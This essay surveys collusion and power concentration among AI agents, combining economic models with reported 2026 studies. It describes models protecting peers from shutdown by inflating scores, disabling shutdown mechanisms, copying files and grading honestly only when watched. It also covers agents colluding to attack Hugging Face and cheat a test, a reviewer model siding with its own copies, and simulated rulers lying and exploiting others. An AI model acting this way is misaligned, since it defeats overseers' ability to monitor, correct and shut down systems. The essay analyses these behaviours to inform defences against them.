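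Rotating monitors is meant to stop them from growing close to the agents they watch. Replacing one copy of a model with another may end collusion that depended on memory, but it leaves in place any habits the copies share. Moving agents between partners can also weaken honest cooperation, which often depends on repeated dealings too.

Market designers try to make collusion hard to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others notice. The European Commission used a similar idea when it made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future price rises. Shared logs have a drawback here, because a log that exposes cheats to the whole market also exposes sellers that undercut a cartel. One solution is to give monitors the full record immediately and competitors only delayed averages.

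New competitors can also break up a cartel. In France, three mobile companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. The three responded with low-cost brands. But a new AI seller built on the same model as the others might join them in keeping prices high.

### Reviewers that protect other agents

A reviewer may side with the agent it is watching even if it gets nothing in return. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, released around the start of April 2026. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained the other model. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Its instructions did not tell it to prevent the shutdown, but it could learn how the two had worked together in the past.

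Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on a study in which all eight models sometimes protected another model. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its files to another server, or graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

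The researchers don't know why this happens. They suggest the cause could be role-play, patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, or a real motive to preserve other models. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, critics suggest that the models were imitating human protectiveness or had recognised the test as artificial. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes the outcome and doesn't imply a motive.

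An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern, but the size of the effect differed from the original, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may instead be reluctant to cause a serious loss to someone they know.

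Any of these explanations would mean that some breaches go unpunished, but the remedies differ. If reviewers are reluctant to cause harm, it may help to hide the penalty and any past relationship with the agent under review from them, and to let another body decide the sanction. Milder first penalties and a real right of appeal might also make them more willing to report honestly. If reviewers instead favour agents they recognise as AI systems, hiding the penalty would help less. Neither study tested these remedies.

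### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case of collusion arose outside a planned study. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face that later led to California's lawsuit. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model.

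More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already in contact when the attack began soon joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They expected the attack to help the group find ways of cheating on the test, and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Such a group would be hard to break up with leniency, which relies on each member putting itself first. However, some agents may have taken requests from others as legitimate instructions, and one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

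The investigation itself also used a model to review some of its own copies. There was too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose copies made up about 5% of the attackers. It often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case in which it lied, but couldn't rule this out. Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*) asked whether the team could have used another company's models. A second reviewer from another company would not have been judging its own copies, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it might still have made some of the same mistakes.

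## When some agents are much stronger than others

Honest monitors and judges achieve little if the other agents can't make a penalty hurt. Suppose a breach gains an agent 10, and the three other agents in its market each respond by taking 6 from it. An agent of ordinary size loses 18 and has no reason to cheat. A much stronger agent may still have one:

- It can absorb the penalty. If it trades on ten times the scale, the same breach gains it 100 and still costs it 18.
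- It can avoid the penalty. If the three refuse to trade with it but it has plenty of other customers, it loses almost nothing.
- It can return the penalty. If it can take 30 from any agent that punishes it, nobody will want to go first.

Fines that rise with the offender's profit deal with absorption. They don't help against an agent that runs the server through which everyone pays.

### One strong punisher among weaker ones

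Unequal power doesn't always weaken enforcement. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) had people play a public goods game in groups of four. They compared four arrangements in which one member had more power to punish than the other three with two in which all four had equal power, controlling for the group's average power.

For example, suppose a group has one strong player, whose punishment points each take 6 tokens from the target, and three weak players, whose points each take 2. The average is 3, the same as in a group of four where everyone's points take 3. If all the others spend one point on an offender, the offender loses 9 tokens in the equal group. In the unequal group, a weak offender loses 10 and the strong one loses only 6.

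Nikiforakis and two co-authors saw reasons to expect that a strong player could either help or hurt cooperation. A strong player can punish free riders alone, so it matters less if the others leave the punishing to someone else. But the strong player has less to fear from punishment, and if it free rides, the others may copy it. The group also depends on that one player's willingness to enforce the norm.

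On the whole, unequal groups were as cooperative and efficient as equal ones. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, but punished more and earned more. This is encouraging, but the strong players had only one kind of advantage. They couldn't take tokens from the pot, leave for another group or stop the others from punishing them.

Unequal stakes seem to do more harm. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl studied groups in which some members gained by contributing even if nobody else did. Punishment did less to raise contributions in these groups than in ordinary ones and was less focused on the worst free riders. A large operator that pays for a shared service because it needs the service anyway could create the same situation.

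### Rivals without a ruler

If nobody can punish a strong agent, the others may have to rely on defending what they hold. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studies when such an arrangement lasts. He defines anarchy as a system where participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and miners fighting off claim jumpers in the California gold rush. Each contestant divides its effort between using what it has and fighting over resources.

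Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, but it lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise the system turns into a hierarchy or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, where nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as among fish in the open sea.

The first condition depends on how decisive contests are. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives a standard formula. If two sides commit efforts A and B, the first side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, is

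Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ).

The exponent m measures decisiveness. At m = 0.5, a side with twice the effort wins about 59% of the time, and at m = 3 it wins about 89%. As m grows without limit, that side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

Suppose two agents repeatedly divide a stock according to the formula, and each puts everything it holds into the next contest. One starts with twice as much as the other. Each contest then raises the ratio of their holdings to the power m.

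| Decisiveness m | Stronger agent's share after one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

An early lead shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1, until one agent has almost everything. The second condition, that each agent keeps enough to survive, can fail even when the lead isn't growing. At m = 1, a weaker agent with a third of the stock would keep that share indefinitely, but if it needs 40% to pay for its servers, it drops out and the other agent takes the rest.

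Hirshleifer also gives a second formula, in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. The first side's chance or share is then

1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))),

where k plays the role of m. This suits contests in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor or the winner gets tired, so a side that makes no effort still keeps something.

Peace is possible only under the second formula. If only the ratio of efforts matters and neither side arms, the smallest effort by one side wins everything, so each has a reason to arm. If the difference matters, a small effort gains only a little, and neither side benefits from arming as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/k. With k = 0.04, peace holds for prizes up to 100. If better refuges halved k, it would hold for prizes up to 200. A very unequal contest can also end in submission. In one of Hirshleifer's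 examples, where the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first side spends about 66, and the second gives up and keeps about 7% of the prize.

### How decisive would contests among AI agents be?

Contests between AI agents could be very decisive. An agent that gains administrator rights over a shared server can lock out every rival at once, as some of Anthropic's agents did. An agent that wins computing power can also get stronger quickly, by starting more copies of itself within minutes. In Hirshleifer's account, fatigue is one of the things that protect the losing side, but software doesn't get tired.

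Other features would make the contests less decisive. An agent that loses a server can start again from backups on separate systems. Private data and separate passwords keep a successful attack on one system from giving the attacker access to others. A limit on how quickly any agent may acquire computing power delays the point at which it can use the gains from one victory to win another. Operators can also switch off an agent that is winning by force, if they notice in time.

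The builders of a market partly control these features, so they can choose a lower m. They could estimate m in a test environment by giving one agent twice the computing budget of another and counting how often the first agent wins.

But small improvements in defence may not help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is very strong, because attacking is difficult and a few weapons are enough to deter it. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so a middling balance can be worse for them than one that clearly favours the attacker. If the same holds for software, a market with weak protection might benefit little from slightly better security but a great deal from properly separated systems.

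A few aggressive agents may be enough to start a general conflict. In the learning model from *War or peace?*, individuals adjust their behavior based on experience, and a small percentage of "dominators" can gradually lead everyone else to imitate them. An open market can't rule out such agents. New abilities add to the risk, as *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that advances in weaponry often drive conflict and less often resolve it.

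### Coalitions of the weak

Weaker agents can act together against a strong one. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that this is how many small human societies remained equal. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* quotes a passage in which he begins by asking why some human societies are egalitarian when the African great apes and human chiefdoms, kingdoms and states all have marked dominance hierarchies.

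Boehm's answer was that these societies also have a hierarchy, but one in which followers dominate their leaders, which he called reverse dominance. *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) describes how it works. Members of a band watch for anyone who boasts, fails to share or acts superior. They tease the offender and stop once the behaviour stops. If teasing doesn't work, they shun the offender. According to P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, Boehm also drew evidence from non-foraging societies.

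Hunter-gatherer bands act early, when a would-be leader is only boasting and a joke is enough to stop the boasting. AI agents would need an equally early sign that one of them is becoming dominant, such as its share of the computing power or the number of systems on which it has administrator rights. If they wait until it has taken something, they may be too late.

Suppose four agents have strengths of 5, 3, 3 and 2, which add when they act together. The next table uses Hirshleifer's first formula.

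| Situation | Strongest agent's side against the rest | Its chance at m = 0.5 | Its chance at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the others unite | 5 to 8 | 44% | 20% |
| The weakest agent stays out | 5 to 6 | 48% | 37% |
| The weakest agent joins the strongest | 7 to 6 | 52% | 61% |
| An agent of strength 3 joins the strongest | 8 to 5 | 56% | 80% |

The strongest agent has a strength of 5 and the others have a combined strength of 8, so they can restrain it if they act together. If an agent of strength 3 switches sides, the balance becomes 8 to 5 in the strongest agent's favor. Even the weakest agent would give it a narrow majority. It therefore needs only one ally, and it can approach whichever agent asks for the least.

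An agent that looks ahead should be wary of the offer. If the strongest and weakest agents defeat the other two and divide the gains in proportion to their strength, the weakest is left facing a partner two and a half times as strong, with no other potential allies. This risk will not deter an agent that expects its operator to delete it next week.

The weakest agent also has a reason to stay out of the coalition, since the two agents of strength 3 outweigh the strongest agent without it. The coalition may also be weaker than the sum of its members' strengths, because its members have to agree on a plan while the strongest agent can act alone. If poor coordination wastes more than 37.5% of the coalition's total strength of 8, the coalition is weaker than the strongest agent, which has a strength of 5.

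### The signal to act together

Coalitions also need to know when to act. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats protecting citizens' rights against officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits on a ruler last only if respecting them is in the ruler's interest, which depends on whether citizens would react together.

Suppose a dominant agent takes 3 from each of two others, A and B. Each agent that challenges it loses 1, and a challenge stops the theft only if both take part. The table gives A's result, then B's.

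| | B challenges | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| A gives in | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

Both agents do better if both challenge, but neither wants to challenge alone. A should act only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will too. In a group of five where everyone has to take part, each agent would have to be about 76% sure that each of the other four will join, if they decide independently.

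A shared rule can provide that confidence if every agent knows it and knows that the others know it. "No agent may hold more than 40% of the computing power" works better than "no agent may abuse its position", because each agent can tell when another has crossed the limit and expect the others to see it too.

The dominant agent can respond by dividing its opponents. If it takes 3 units from A alone and gives 1 to B, B loses by joining a challenge. B will help only if it expects to be the next target, or expects the others to penalise it for standing aside. Weingast warns that citizens will find it hard to resolve such asymmetries without some central coordination.

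The same reasoning applies to those who carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that widely known human rights laws can restrain governments by changing what administrators expect of one another when they receive an order to violate rights. A strong agent that relies on other agents to move money or change code could be restrained in the same way. If those agents all share one published list of orders to refuse, each can expect the rest to refuse them too.

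It is unclear whether AI agents would use such a signal. In the simulated town, the dishonest host's victims never did more than complain, but they had no rule for when to act.

### Bosses, kings and a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one AI agent gains power over a shared resource and the others cannot restrain that agent. It adapts a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 280 people played once in groups of four.

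The AI version lasted up to 12 rounds. Four copies of one model shared a pool of $120, and each could take up to $30 a round. The money they left doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, so they could take a total of $60 from a full pool without shrinking it. If they left less than $12, the pool collapsed. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

Taking $3 therefore gained an agent $1 and lost it $0.75, while each of the others also lost $0.75. Borah compared four versions:

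1. All four agents have equal power and choose at the same time.
2. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit.
3. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left.
4. The king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it.

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per model and version.

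| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 47% | 23% | 13% |

Borah also tested five other models, and averaged across all eleven, survival fell with each added power. The limit on the boss made a large difference, with pools lasting an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The chance to lie affected survival less, although kings misstated the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by making it look smaller.

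The kings that destroyed the pool also hurt themselves. In GPT-4o mini's groups, the pool collapsed in the first round, leaving the king with about $25 and each of the others with about $6. GPT-4o's agents averaged $238 each over the full game. The kings took too much even though, in a separate quiz, every model usually recognised that restraint earns more over several rounds.

A more competent ruler is harder to detect because it can take a large share without exhausting the resource. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75 and explained that sustainability no longer mattered. GPT-5's boss took close to its full $30 each round, while the other three took about $9 each. The group's total of $57 was just within what the pool could replace, so the resource lasted even though the boss took more than half. Whether the resource survives is therefore a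 poor test of whether power is under control.

The human kings took $18.16 on average, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in the first round. GPT-4o mini's kings took $72.60. The AI kings took these amounts even though they had future harvests to protect, while the people played only once. In another version of the human experiment, players started with their own money and chose how much to put in a group fund. The payoffs were equivalent, but kings took only $0.63 on average. People were apparently much less willing to take what others had given than to take from a common pool. Borah did not run that version with AI agents.

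These results show what power does when there is nothing to check it. The agents couldn't talk, punish, form a coalition or leave.

### How large a group can grow before leaving stops working

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models agents that save money by forming groups. Each group has a leader that makes decisions for its members. The leader can exploit a member for private gain, and the member can then quit.

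A group of n agents, including the leader, pays a fixed cost K each round and splits it equally. If one member leaves, the leader's own share rises from K/n to K/(n − 1), an increase of

K / (n(n − 1)).

This amount shrinks quickly as the group grows. With K = 1, the leader loses 0.17 a round when a group of three loses a member, but only about 0.001 when a group of 30 does.

Now suppose the leader gains x a round by exploiting one member, who can't leave for L rounds. The game continues after each round with chance d, which works like the discount factor in the earlier calculations. The leader's expected gain before the member can leave is

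x + xd + … + xdᴸ⁻¹ = x(1 − dᴸ) / (1 − d).

The member then leaves with chance a, and the leader pays the higher share from that point on. Its expected loss is

a × dᴸ × K / (n(n − 1)(1 − d)).

Exploitation doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the size limit:

n(n − 1) ≤ aKdᴸ / (x(1 − dᴸ)).

With the values Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used (K = 1, x = 0.4, d = 0.99, L = 5 and a = 1), the right-hand side is about 48.5. A group of seven meets the condition, since 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight doesn't, since 8 × 7 = 56. In a group of seven, the leader would gain 1.96 by exploiting a member and lose 2.26 when the member left. In a group of 30, it would gain the same 1.96 but lose only 0.11.

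A group also needs at least three members to be worth joining. Each member loses 0.6 a round by giving up control of its own decisions, and in a smaller group, sharing the cost saves it less than that. So if thirty agents all want to belong to a group with an accountable leader, they must form between five and ten groups.

The limit depends heavily on how easily members can leave. The largest accountable group would have 16 agents instead of seven if members could leave after every round, but only three if they had to wait 20 rounds. It would have five if only half of exploited members noticed and left.

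### Thirty agents choosing their leaders

The team then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents built on GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds. Agents could form groups, volunteer to lead them, or stay independent. Exploited members always left at the end of the period. Five simulations began with all 30 agents in one group, and the other five began with every agent on its own.

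| Result | Began as one group | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several groups of accountable size formed in every simulation, but they didn't last. Agents moved to larger groups to share the burden among more members, the leaders of those groups exploited them, and the agents left and formed new groups. A share above 100% means that the other members ended up worse off overall than if they had stayed independent.

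Exit seems to have failed mainly because members who left could be replaced. The model assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations new members arrived and old ones could return. If a replacement comes after five rounds, the leader of a group of three loses only 0.78 by exploiting a member, well below its gain of 1.96. Exit would then restrain the leader only in a group of two, which is too small to be worth joining.

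A public record of exploitation might prevent this by warning possible replacements. The agents in the simulations could see which groups existed but not whom their leaders had exploited, so they could not tell a bad leader from a good one.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also asked a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, what it would do in the same situations. Sol and Luna both nearly always volunteered to lead. Across 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to exploit at least one more member 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher costs after members left, while Sol's mostly concerned how soon others would replace them. Sol's reasoning was often sound in this environment, so a more capable leader may need a stronger check. However, Sol never ran a society itself, and comparing one pair of models can't establish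 a trend.

### Ways to keep power divided

In 1961, the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout described polycentric governance, in which several independent centres of authority compete for members and cooperate where that helps them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that members of Chilean fisheries behaved somewhat like this in an experiment. The members often formed a single large coalition when monitoring was cheap, but formed more coalitions, and much smaller ones, when they had no monitoring.

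Separate centres protect AI agents only if the agents can, in practice, move between them. An agent that leaves a market should be able to take its records, reputation and unfinished contracts with it, and no centre should control something that every other centre needs. Separate centres may also behave alike if their leaders run on the same model, and if all the leaders exploit their members, an agent has nowhere better to go.

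Limits on size help by keeping any agent from becoming too strong to punish. The difference between Borah's bosses and kings shows how much a simple cap can do, although software enforced that cap and no agent could get around it. In an open market, the limit has to apply to everything one operator controls, because otherwise the operator could split a large agent into ten smaller ones. The limit could also restrict honest agents that grew by serving customers well. A limit on computing power or administrator rights would be easier to justify than a limit on sales.

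Weaker agents also need a protected right to sanction. For example, a rule could bar a strong agent from cutting off an agent that has reported it until someone has judged the report. Strong agents could also leave deposits with a separate body, so that weaker agents could collect fines without having to overpower the offender. Another option is to vote a leader out, but AI agents have rarely used it so far.

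### The case for one strong authority

Dividing 30 agents into five groups of six costs more than putting them all in one group, because each group has its own fixed cost. Including the members' loss of control, the total cost per round is 20 for five groups, 18.4 for one group and 30 if every agent stays independent. A single group with an honest leader would therefore be the best arrangement. But if the leader exploited a member, that member's cost would be about 1.03 per round, slightly more than its cost of 1 if it were independent.

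A single authority can also act faster because it doesn't have to wait for a coalition to agree. Robert Axelrod, whom Nikiforakis et al. quote, thought punishment by a few very powerful actors can often establish a norm even if nobody else enforces it. A strong enforcer matters most when contests are decisive. If an agent with a small lead can take everything within minutes, separate centres may become its next targets, and something stronger than any one of them has to stop it.

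It is hard to make the authority strong enough to restrain the strongest agent without making it the new threat. In the coalition example, it would need a strength above 5. If it had a strength of 6, the four agents together, with a strength of 13, could still restrain it. But if it joined forces with the strongest agent, the two would outweigh the other three agents by 11 to 8.

Capping each agent's strength can solve this. With a cap of 3, the four agents have strengths of 3, 3, 3 and 2, and an authority with a strength of 4 can restrain any one of them. If the authority sides with an agent of strength 3, the other three agents still outweigh the pair, but only by 8 to 7. This again depends on the three acting together.
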